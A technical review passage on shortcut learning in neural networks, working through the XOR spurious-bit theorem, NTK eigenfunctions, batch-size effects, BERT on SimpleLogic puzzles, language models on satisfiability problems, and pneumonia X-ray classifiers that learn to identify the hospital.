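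The loss also explains why the shortcut persists. Suppose the core units add h to the score of the correct label, and the shortcut units add g when the shortcut is right and subtract g when it is wrong. With λ = 0.1 and no core feature, the best g is ln 9, or about 2.20. Qiu and colleagues write that the best g falls to zero as h grows without limit. Their loss formula gives a different answer. For large h, the loss is close to

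e^(−h) (0.9e^(−g) + 0.1e^g),

which is smallest when g = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, however large h becomes. So even a network that has fully learned the core rule lowers its loss by keeping half of the shortcut's original strength. This does no harm to its predictions as long as h is larger than g, because the core units then outvote the shortcut on every example.

Qiu and colleagues did not prove the whole sequence. Their calculation of the slowdown starts with a network that has already learned the shortcut, and their explanation of persistence assumes that the two groups of units have already separated.

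### XOR with one misleading bit

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed training from random starting weights until the network had learned the shortcut. They used the smallest case in which the core feature depends on two bits and the shortcut on one.

Each input has d bits with values +1 or −1. The label is y = −x1x2, which is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they match. The third bit, x3, equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The other d − 3 bits are random. If λ = 0.1, a model that copies x3 is 90% accurate.

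| Test data | x3 equals the label | Copy x3 | XOR of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| x3 uninformative | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation reversed | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Its worst-group accuracy is 0 percent in all three cases. Unlike under complete confounding, the problem shows up in an i.i.d. test, but only as a 10 percent error rate, which a designer might attribute to noisy labels.

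The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has a weight for every input bit and one output weight, a, and the network averages the units' contributions. Four units are enough to compute XOR:

½ [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)].

If the first two bits differ, one of the first two terms is 2 and the others are 0, so the output is +1. If they match, one of the last two terms is 2, and the output is −1. A unit with a positive output weight therefore has to learn the difference x1 − x2, and a unit with a negative output weight has to learn the sum x1 + x2. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this part of a unit's weights the signal component, and they call its weight on x3 the spurious component.

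### Why one bit gives a stronger early signal than two

At first the weights are tiny and the outputs are close to zero, so all examples have equal influence. The gradient step on a unit's weight for bit xj is then proportional to a times the average of y·xj over all examples, counting those that don't activate the unit as zero.

For the third bit with λ = 0.1, y·x3 is +1 on 90 percent of examples and −1 on 10 percent, so it averages 0.8. A typical unit is active on about half the examples, so the signal it gets is 0.4a, or (½ − λ)a in general. This signal hardly depends on the unit's other weights, so every unit gets it immediately.

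For the first bit, y·x1 = −x1x2x1 = −x2, which averages to zero, so x1 alone gives no information about the label. The same is true of x2. The only gradient comes from units that activate more often for one value of x2 than for the other. This difference is small at the start of training because x2 is one of d bits in the unit's weighted sum, and flipping it rarely switches the unit on or off.

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the size of the step in the signal direction as

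(√2/4) |a| P,

where P is the probability that the rest of the weighted sum is close enough to zero for the first two bits to decide whether the unit activates. With d = 100 and typical starting weights, P is about 0.11 and the step about 0.04|a|, a tenth of the step on x3. The gap widens in proportion to √d, so with 10,000 bits the step on x3 would be about 100 times as large.

Under complete confounding, the minimum-degree rule describes which function a network ends up with. Here, only one of the two features fits every label, and the preference for low degree means that the network learns the lower-degree feature faster.

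### The phases of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, Ia, Ib and II. In phase Ia, each unit's weight on x3 acquires the same sign as its output weight. A unit with a positive output weight raises the score for the label +1, so it should activate when x3 is +1. About half the units start with the wrong sign, and gradient descent pushes their weight on x3 through zero. With the settings of the simulation described below, a typical unit would need only about five steps.

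In phase Ib, the weight on x3 and the output weight both grow exponentially, because increasing either one increases the gradient on the other. The signal component grows at a comparable percentage rate, and nothing suppresses it yet. But the weight on x3 starts the phase so much larger than the signal component that by the end the network's answer is almost always x3.

Phase II takes up most of the training. An example's margin is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is confident. By now the margins are nearly equal and opposite, about +m for majority examples and −m for minority examples, where m grows with the square of the weights on x3. Each step changes those weights in proportion to

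1 − λ − S(m),

where S(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the network gives to the label x3 suggests. At m = 0 this is ½ − λ. As m grows it shrinks towards zero, and the shortcut's growth slows.

The signal component is now harder to learn for two reasons. XOR is right on all the majority examples, so they would support it as well as the minority examples do, but they have little influence left because the network already gives their correct labels a high probability. The minority examples still have a large influence, but there are few of them.

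The other problem is that x3 now controls which units activate. A unit with a large positive weight on x3 is active when x3 = +1 and inactive when x3 = −1, almost regardless of the first two bits. Among the examples that activate it, −x2 still averages zero, so the small difference that supplied a gradient for x1 has disappeared. Qiu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a unit with large enough spurious weights gets no gradient on the core bits.

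### The theorem

The main theorem covers networks with many inputs. It requires λ ≪ 1/log d, meaning that λ log d tends to zero as d grows. Under this condition and some limits on the network and the training settings, after a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η (slightly fewer for larger starting weights), where η is the learning rate,

- accuracy on the majority group is at least 1 − d^(−C),
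- accuracy on the minority group is at most d^(−C),

for a large constant C. As d grows, majority-group accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority-group accuracy to 0.

The minority group's accuracy falls below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the network outputs x3, which is wrong on exactly those examples. The network fails even though it has enough data to learn XOR if the misleading bit were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar build on Margalit Glasgow's proof that, without that bit, the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly d examples, up to powers of log d.

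The condition on λ comes from phase II. The proof follows the margin m until it reaches about log log d, when each majority example has an influence of roughly e^(−m) = 1/log d. If λ were larger than this, the pull from minority examples would outweigh that from majority examples and the weights on x3 would begin to shrink, but the proof requires them to keep growing. The analysis of phases Ia and Ib does not need this condition, so it also holds when λ is a fixed number.

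The theorem describes the network at only one stage of training, so it doesn't show that the shortcut would still dominate after ten times as many steps. It also assumes that each batch contains more than d log⁶(d)/θ² new examples, where θ is the size of the starting weights. Batches that large give nearly the same gradient as the whole distribution would.

### The simulation and what happens when λ stays constant

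LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a network of ten hidden units on inputs of d = 100 bits, with λ = 0.1, θ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples. The weights behaved as the theory predicts. Some weights on x3 started in the wrong direction, reversed, and then grew exponentially. Their growth later slowed but did not stop, and the signal components stayed small.

This run illustrates the theorem but can't test its condition on λ. For d = 100, 1/log d is about 0.22, so 0.1 is smaller, but "much smaller" has a definite meaning only as d grows.

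With larger values of λ, the weights on x3 first grew and then shrank. Around step 500, several units with little weight on x3 began to learn XOR, while others kept the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues' experiments had produced the same split. In runs with 50 units, a large enough λ eventually led to perfect classification of both groups of examples.

The phase II formula suggests why. If λ is fixed, the shortcut stops growing when S(m) = 1 − λ, which gives m = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1, m is 2.20, the same balance Qiu and colleagues found for a network that uses only the shortcut. Minority examples then keep a constant share of the gradient, and XOR can slowly grow.

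LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a simplified model of a single unit, in which the signal component grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has reached its balance. The signal always overtakes the shortcut in this model, but the wait can be long. The next table applies their formula with the simulation's learning rate and a starting signal component of 0.001, typical of its initial weights.

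| λ | Growth rate R | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | about 11,000 |

These figures are probably too optimistic. In the simulation with λ = 0.1, the signal components remained suppressed, so either the run ended too soon or real units learn XOR more slowly than the simplified unit does. The second explanation is plausible because the model treats the signal's growth rule as exact, while in the full proof it is only an upper bound. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence for constant λ as preliminary. Qiu and colleagues' networks learned a ten-bit parity with a misleading feature beside it, which supports the view that networks eventually learn the core rule if new examples keep arriving.

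### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The XOR analysis attributes the shortcut's advantage to its low degree. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) instead attributes shortcuts to the number of training examples that share a feature.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It is the dot product of two gradients, one for each input, of the network's output with respect to all its weights. The network tends to learn two inputs together when their kernel value is large.

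An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across all inputs that the kernel multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue, without changing the pattern's shape. If the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and the loss is squared error, the error in each pattern shrinks independently. After time t, the remaining share is

e^(−ηκt),

where κ is the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues, the "top" eigenfunctions, are therefore the first that the network learns.

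Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenfunctions for linear networks, which have no ReLU or other activation function. Their data came in clusters, each scattered around its own centre. In the simplest case, the centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin, and each cluster has its own eigenfunction. If a cluster contains a share π of the data and the average scatter is V, then the eigenvalue is V + π, and the weight that the trained network gives to the eigenfunction is

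π / (V + π).

Larger clusters have an advantage in both. Suppose two clusters each contain 45 percent of the data and follow the shortcut, while two others each contain 5 percent and contradict it.

| Scatter V | Learning speed, large cluster relative to small | Final weight, large cluster relative to small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 3.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 6.5 times |

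The two ratios always multiply to 9, the ratio of the cluster sizes. When the clusters are tight, the network learns the shortcut much sooner but ends up giving the two features similar weights. When the clusters are widely scattered, it learns both features at similar speeds but ends up giving the shortcut more weight. Early learning of a shortcut and lasting reliance on it are therefore separate effects in this model, and either can be large while the other is small.

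Lim and colleagues' analysis also shows that the preference for small weights and large margins, which Puli and colleagues blamed for shortcut learning, is not the only cause. One remedy penalises large outputs so that training stops increasing the margin. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those of a network trained with squared error, which still favour the larger clusters.

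Lim and colleagues also checked for this pattern in nonlinear networks. They gave handwritten digits a small patch in one corner that usually matched the label, and a two-layer network's top eigenfunctions concentrated on the patch. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to 49 aligned the shortcut more closely with the top eigenfunctions. In a larger image network trained to recognise blonde hair, the shortcut labels also aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions than the correct labels did. The researchers chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so its higher accuracy on them means little, but the alignment is still informative.

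The linear theory doesn't explain the XOR case. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, all the bits have the same variance and no two are correlated, so x1, x2 and x3 have equal eigenvalues in a linear network's kernel. A linear network learns the shortcut because no linear function computes XOR. The best linear fit to the labels is (1 − 2λ)x3, which copies the shortcut for every λ below one half, however long training lasts.

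Nonlinear kernels can represent XOR, and for them degree does matter. In the random features model that Abbe and colleagues used to prove the minimum-degree rule, the eigenvalue of a product of k of the d input bits is proportional to 1/d^k when all inputs are equally likely. With 100 input bits, a single bit would have an eigenvalue roughly 100 times that of a product of two bits. But that model keeps its hidden weights fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network changes them throughout training, which is how its shortcut units stop depending on the first two bits.

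### Batch size and the evolutionary game

Li and colleagues start from Qiu and colleagues' separate groups of units and model training as an evolutionary game, in which players choose strategies and strategies with high payoffs spread. The players are the training examples. An example follows the "core" strategy if its gradient mainly trains the core group of units, and the "shortcut" strategy if it mainly trains the shortcut group. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after a training step. Occasionally an example switches strategy at random, which Li and colleagues call a mutation.

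An example gains most when the other examples train the same units, so the game has two stable outcomes, in which either all examples use the core strategy or all use the shortcut. Li and colleagues asked which outcome prevails in the long run if mutations are very rare.

Full-batch gradient descent uses all the examples at every step, so a strategy's payoff depends on how many of them follow it. Under the theorem's conditions, the core strategy has the higher payoff only if more than half the examples already follow it. If all 60,000 examples in a training set start with the shortcut, more than 30,000 would have to switch to the core strategy at about the same time. Changing from the core strategy to the shortcut takes fewer switches, and in the long run all examples follow the shortcut.

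Mini-batch descent splits the examples at random into small batches and takes a step on each. If 128 examples switch to the core strategy and all happen to land in one batch of 128, they reinforce one another fully. Li and colleagues assume that examples get a higher payoff when their whole batch follows the core strategy than when it all follows the shortcut. The 128 examples then have a higher payoff than the rest, and their strategy spreads. This coincidence is extremely improbable, but the theorem sets no limit on time. It concludes that all examples end up on the core strategy if the training set is large enough.

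Li and colleagues compared full-batch and mini-batch training on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90 percent of the time. Both networks fitted all the training examples. After full-batch training, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, while after training with batches of 128 they separated by digit. The accuracy figures are less persuasive. On test images from the same source as the training data, the full-batch network scored 97.10 percent and the mini-batch network 98.06 percent. Copying the colour would score only 90 percent, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. Even if every mistake was on an image with a misleading colour, the full-batch network would have classified about 71 percent of those images correctly, and the mini-batch network about 81 percent.

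The conclusion seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which mini-batch descent learns the shortcut, but their batches are so large that they behave much like a full batch. The XOR analysis therefore has almost none of the randomness that drives the game-theory result. In the XOR simulation, with 5,000 examples per batch, the random error in the initial gradient is about 0.01|a|, compared with a gradient of 0.04|a| in the signal direction and 0.4|a| on x3. With batches of 128, the error would be about 0.06|a|, larger than the gradient in the signal direction.

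The two accounts also start with different networks. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains separate groups of core and shortcut units, each able to recognise its feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights, and their theorem is about a network in which the core units fail to form. Small batches might help existing core units outweigh the shortcut without helping core units form.

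The XOR theorem also covers only about the first log(d)/η training steps, while the game runs forever. Li and colleagues warn that a network may learn the shortcut so thoroughly early on that the change becomes very hard to reverse, and that the core strategy's advantage shrinks as the network fits its remaining errors by memorising noise. They also use squared error instead of logistic loss, allow each example only two strategies, and call their match between the game and real mini-batches approximate. The conditions of their mini-batch theorem don't include the share of examples that contradict the shortcut, although in the XOR analysis that share determines whether any gradient remains for learning the core feature.

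## Logical deduction learned from labelled examples

In the XOR experiments, researchers added a misleading bit alongside the rule they wanted the network to learn. Logic puzzles already contain misleading features, since simple counts taken from a puzzle help to predict its answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied how such counts affect BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018.

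They used a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Here is a small example:

- Facts: Alice is calm. Alice is kind.
- Rules: If calm, then brave. If brave and kind, then proud. If proud and rude, then happy.
- Query: Alice is proud.

A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It adds the conclusion of each rule whose conditions are all known to the set of known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first pass adds "brave" and the second adds "proud", so the label is "true" and the puzzle has a depth of two. The label for the query "Alice is happy" would be "false", because nothing establishes that Alice is rude.

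The adjectives are arbitrary names with no meaning. A puzzle contains 5 to 30 of them and at most four times as many rules. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the depth is at most six.

### A version of BERT that solves every puzzle

Zhang and colleagues first ruled out the possibility that BERT is too small for the task. They set its weights by hand so that it performs forward chaining. The first layer converts the text into a list of rules, and each later layer carries out one pass. Within a pass, the network gives each condition of a rule a value between 0.8 and 1 if it has already proved that condition, and between 0 and 0.2 if it hasn't. It then adds the three values and applies this formula to their sum, s:

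10 [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1, which marks the conclusion as proved. If any condition does not hold, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

A BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle up to depth n − 2 in this way. The standard version has 12 layers, and the hand-set network made no errors up to depth 10. BERT can therefore compute the target function, and the open question is whether training finds it.

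### Accuracy within and across samples

Drawing puzzles with equal probability would give a poor training set, because more than 99.99 percent of all puzzles have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rule-priority sampling (RP) picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the puzzle at random, and computes the label by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling (LP) first assigns each adjective a value of true or false, then generates random rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, and a puzzle's correct label doesn't depend on which method produced it.

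The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 at each depth, and set some aside for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
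| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 |

A model trained on a mixture of both kinds again had high accuracy on that mixture, scoring 95.6 percent at depth 6. The researchers then changed the label-priority method slightly so that true queries tended to have more alternative proofs. On these puzzles, the same model scored 55.2 percent at depth 6.

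The failure can happen even though both training sources cover the whole range of puzzles, because a source can give every input some chance of appearing and still leave two rules confounded in any sample of realistic size. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. One rule is true of a pair of numbers when the first is at least as large as the second, and the other is true only when the first is strictly larger. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens on average once in 2^m random pairs of m-bit numbers. The paper's theorem implies that for 20-bit numbers, any learner with fewer than 524,288 random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules.

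Guy Van den Broeck, a co-author of the SimpleLogic paper, started a transformer with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and found that further training on examples of the problem can make the solution inexact. György and colleagues, who cite this finding, attribute it to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the weights towards wider margins on the training examples even when every answer is already right.

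### Why more rules make "true" likelier

Adding a rule to a puzzle can change its label from "false" to "true" but never the other way, because a proof stays valid when more rules are available. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Suppose a puzzle has ten adjectives, three of which are facts, and the query is one of the other seven. Suppose also that each rule has one condition, and that its condition and conclusion are two different adjectives picked at random. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible rules, and three of them lead directly from a fact to the query. A random rule therefore proves the query in one step with probability 3/90, or 1/30. The chance that at least one of r rules does so is

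1 − (29/30)^r.

| Number of rules | Chance of a one-step proof |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 40 | 74% |

Longer proofs would raise all these figures.

Puzzles are also more often false when their rules have more conditions. A random rule with three conditions proves the query in one step only if its conditions are exactly the three facts (a chance of 1/120) and its conclusion is the query (a chance of 1/7). The combined chance is 1/840, which is 28 times smaller than for a rule with one condition.

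Both patterns appear in the rule-priority data. Of the puzzles with 38 rules, 49.9 percent are true, compared with 92.7 percent of those with 80 rules. The number of rules predicts the label because it helps to determine it, like the first bit in the three-bit majority example. The correlation is therefore not a collection error like a hospital's mark on an X-ray, but the number of rules is still the wrong thing to rely on.

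Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern should occur in any data set not deliberately built to avoid it. Monotonicity doesn't determine how strong the pattern is, though. In their plots, "true" becomes more common at different rates under rule-priority, label-priority and uniform sampling. A model that has learned one of these rates will misjudge puzzles from another source.

### Balancing the features away

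To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced version of the rule-priority data. For each number of rules up to 80, half the puzzles were true. They also kept the original mix of rule counts, so they had to generate ten times as many puzzles and discard most of them. Balancing up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times as many.

At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary rule-priority data scored 95.5 percent on ordinary puzzles but only 88.3 percent on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only a reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop. That is a little too strong, because the balanced puzzles may be slightly harder. The model trained on balanced data also scored lower on them (94.4 percent, against 97.0 percent on ordinary puzzles). But the first model's drop was nearly three times as large, so it probably did use the number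 of rules.

Balanced training also raised accuracy on label-priority puzzles at depth 6 from 57.3 to 68.1 percent, but most of the gap remained.

Removing several features together requires generating many more puzzles than removing one. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with certain feature values are true. To end up with the same number of these puzzles but have half of them false, a designer has to generate about 0.5/(1 − p) times as many. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each additional feature makes the label more predictable. Rule length here includes the conclusion, and a fact counts as a rule of length one.

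| Puzzles with | Share true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

They conclude that removing all such features is computationally infeasible, especially since nobody can list them all.

Designers can avoid the waste of generating puzzles at random and discarding most of them by building puzzles in pairs. In the example about Alice, replacing "If calm, then brave" with "If rude, then brave" changes the label for "proud" to "false". The numbers of facts, rules and conditions stay the same, so a data set made of such pairs balances all three counts at once. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar method, which makes nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. This weakens the correlation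 between simple features and the label, but non-linear models may still exploit more complex features. For example, a model could distinguish the two Alice puzzles by checking whether any rule has only facts as its conditions, which is true only of the original.

No method could balance every feature, because the label itself, whether the rules prove the query, is a feature of the puzzle. Another feature, whether the query has a proof of at most three steps, predicts the label well. A network would compute this feature if it ran forward chaining correctly but stopped after three passes.

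### No reasoning, or an incomplete procedure

Zhang and colleagues argue that the correct function is the same for every sample, so a model that fails on one of them "has not learned to reason". BERT's failure proves that it hadn't learned the exact function, but not that it had learned only statistical features, since a network that ran a few correct passes and then guessed would also fail on deep puzzles.

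The two models in the table seem to have failed in different ways. The one trained on rule-priority puzzles scored above 99 percent on label-priority puzzles up to depth 2, and its accuracy then fell steadily with depth. It had probably learned to chain a few steps, since counts alone are unlikely to give such high scores on puzzles where they relate to the label differently.

The model trained on label-priority puzzles scored 66.9 percent on rule-priority puzzles of depth 1, so it couldn't reliably apply even a single rule there. Its accuracy also rose from 53.0 percent at depth 2 to 69.2 percent at depth 6, whereas a procedure that ran out of steps should do worse on deeper puzzles. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion seems about right for this model.

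### Training on written steps

BERT had to answer without first writing out any steps. György and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ten-layer transformer that generates text, using puzzles with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. They trained one version to answer directly and another on examples in which forward chaining was written out line by line before the answer.

After training on rule-priority puzzles with written steps, the model scored 100 percent on new rule-priority puzzles and 99.9 percent on label-priority ones, or no more than three errors on a test of about 2,000 puzzles. The model that answered directly did much worse on both. The number of rules may predict the final "yes", but it can't predict which fact comes next in a derivation, so the written steps distinguish the shortcut from the target function. Writing those steps requires knowing the correct procedure,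 though, so this remedy is similar to building in a known symmetry.

A model trained this way can still learn a procedure that works only for familiar symbols. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on similar puzzles with written steps, then tested them with symbols absent from training. The standard transformer failed even when only the query was a new symbol. It left the new symbol out of its derivation or replaced it with a familiar one.

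The model failed on new symbols partly because, during training, the vectors for the unused symbols moved so close together that it could hardly tell them apart. Freezing all the symbols' vectors at their random starting values allowed the models to reason with new symbols, and adding a mechanism to copy symbols from the input improved accuracy further. The original model had learned forward chaining for only one set of names, which is better described as an incomplete procedure than as no reasoning.

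### Training on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps and is rewarded when its final answer is correct, so no one else has to write them out. In one experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained only on problems of at most four steps solved problems of up to 11. The paper's full title includes the qualification "only with the right data". A reward for the answer alone can also reinforce a shortcut, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models relied on shortcuts less when they were also rewarded for correct intermediate steps.

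Evidence on larger models comes from satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x or not y", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true, or to report that none exist. Here, too, a count predicts the answer because of the logic. With three variables per clause, a random clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a problem with n variables and m clauses has on average

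2^n (7/8)^m

solutions. For ten variables, this is about 71 with 20 clauses and 0.02 with 80. A long problem is therefore probably unsatisfiable.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on satisfiability problems with up to ten variables in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* Near 4.3 clauses per variable, satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems are about equally common, so the number of clauses barely helps predict the answer. In this region, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell to about 10 percent. This drop doesn't prove the models had been relying on the clause count, because ordinary solvers also take longest on these problems.

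DeepSeek R1, trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, did better in the hard region than the other models in the easy ones. It was also nearly perfect on Horn-SAT, whose clauses include rules like those in SimpleLogic. Its written reasoning, which Hazra and colleagues call incomplete, resembled a systematic search with backtracking, but it sometimes stopped before trying every branch or overlooked a clause.

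Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They gave seven openly available models problems from several families, with two variables per clause. In three families, every problem is satisfiable. The table gives results for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, on problems with 50 clauses. Each row covers ten problems in six wordings.

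| Family | True answer | Correct yes-or-no answers | Valid assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | satisfiable | 100% | 98.3% |
| MonoBridge | satisfiable | 100% | 83.3% |
| EquivalenceCore | satisfiable | 100% | 8.3% |
| ImplicationCycle | unsatisfiable | 56.7% | none exist |

Always answering "satisfiable" would also score 100 percent in the first three rows, so only the valid assignments show whether the model solved those problems.

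Some of the models' errors correlated with features of the problem. MonoBridge problems contain one group of clauses that favours making variables true and another that favours making them false. Models did worst when the groups were about equal in size and better when one was much larger, which would be expected if they tended to give every variable the value favoured by the larger group. Shuffling the clauses also changed accuracy in every family, although clause order doesn't affect the answer. Rewriting the clauses as short stories lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, but Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of extracting the clauses from the text.

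An assignment counts as valid only if every variable is right, so the 8.3 percent in the table does not necessarily mean that the model failed completely to reason. In an EquivalenceCore problem with 50 clauses, about 25 variables each have to match or oppose another variable. A model that got each of them right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would produce a valid assignment only 7 percent of the time.

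## Chest X-ray classifiers that identify the hospital

Forward chaining labels every SimpleLogic puzzle correctly, but nobody can write down an equivalent rule for pneumonia on a chest X-ray, so a designer has only images and labels taken from doctors' reports. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on such data and found that the networks could raise their scores by identifying the hospital an image came from.

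### Three sources of X-rays

The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Source | X-rays | Share labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, so staff X-rayed them with portable machines, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was also higher partly because the software that read its reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

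Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC on images not used in training.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both together | Indiana |
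|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, much higher than on either hospital's part of it, so its advantage must come from comparisons between images from different hospitals. A rule that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients had an AUC of 0.861 on the same test set.

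A network could easily follow that rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

### What the hospital alone is worth

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 900 of A's and 100 of B's show pneumonia. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal whether a network relied on the hospital. A network that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 95 percent of the time, and knowing the hospital wouldn't raise that figure, because most X-rays from each hospital show no pneumonia.

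A classifier can raise its AUC by identifying the hospital. Suppose it scores every image from hospital A higher than every image from hospital B. AUC is based on comparing the scores in every pair of one image with pneumonia and one without.

- In 46.9 percent of pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from A and the other from B. The rule ranks these pairs correctly.
- In 4.8 percent, the image with pneumonia comes from B and the other from A. The rule ranks these pairs wrongly.
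- In the other 48.3 percent, both images come from the same hospital and have the same score, which counts as half right.

The AUC is 0.469 + 0.483/2 = 0.71, although the rule uses nothing from the lungs.

Zech and colleagues ran this experiment with real images. They selected 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent. The two middle columns of the next table are calculations. The second calculation assumes that a network first sorts images by hospital, then ranks the images within each hospital as well as the network trained on equal rates did.

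| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Hospital, then lungs | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | – | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks' scores on the two hospitals fall on either side of the calculated scores, so identifying the hospital is enough to explain the gain. The same calculation for the original data, using the joint network's scores of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, gives about 0.93, so better reading of the lungs can explain almost none of the gain there.

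The harm at outside hospitals is less certain. The Indiana scores fell as the rates moved apart, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95 percent intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). With the original data, the joint network had the best Indiana score of the three. Its score of 0.931 overstated how well it would do elsewhere, but this doesn't show that training on a single hospital would have been better.

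### Metal markers and scanner traces

Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance and position vary between hospitals. Heat maps of the hospital-naming network, which show the image regions that most affect its output, often highlighted this token. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes the pneumonia classifier as having learned to detect the token, but Zech and colleagues made these maps from the hospital-naming network. The maps show that the token was available as a shortcut, and the AUC figures are better evidence that the pneumonia network used information about the hospital.

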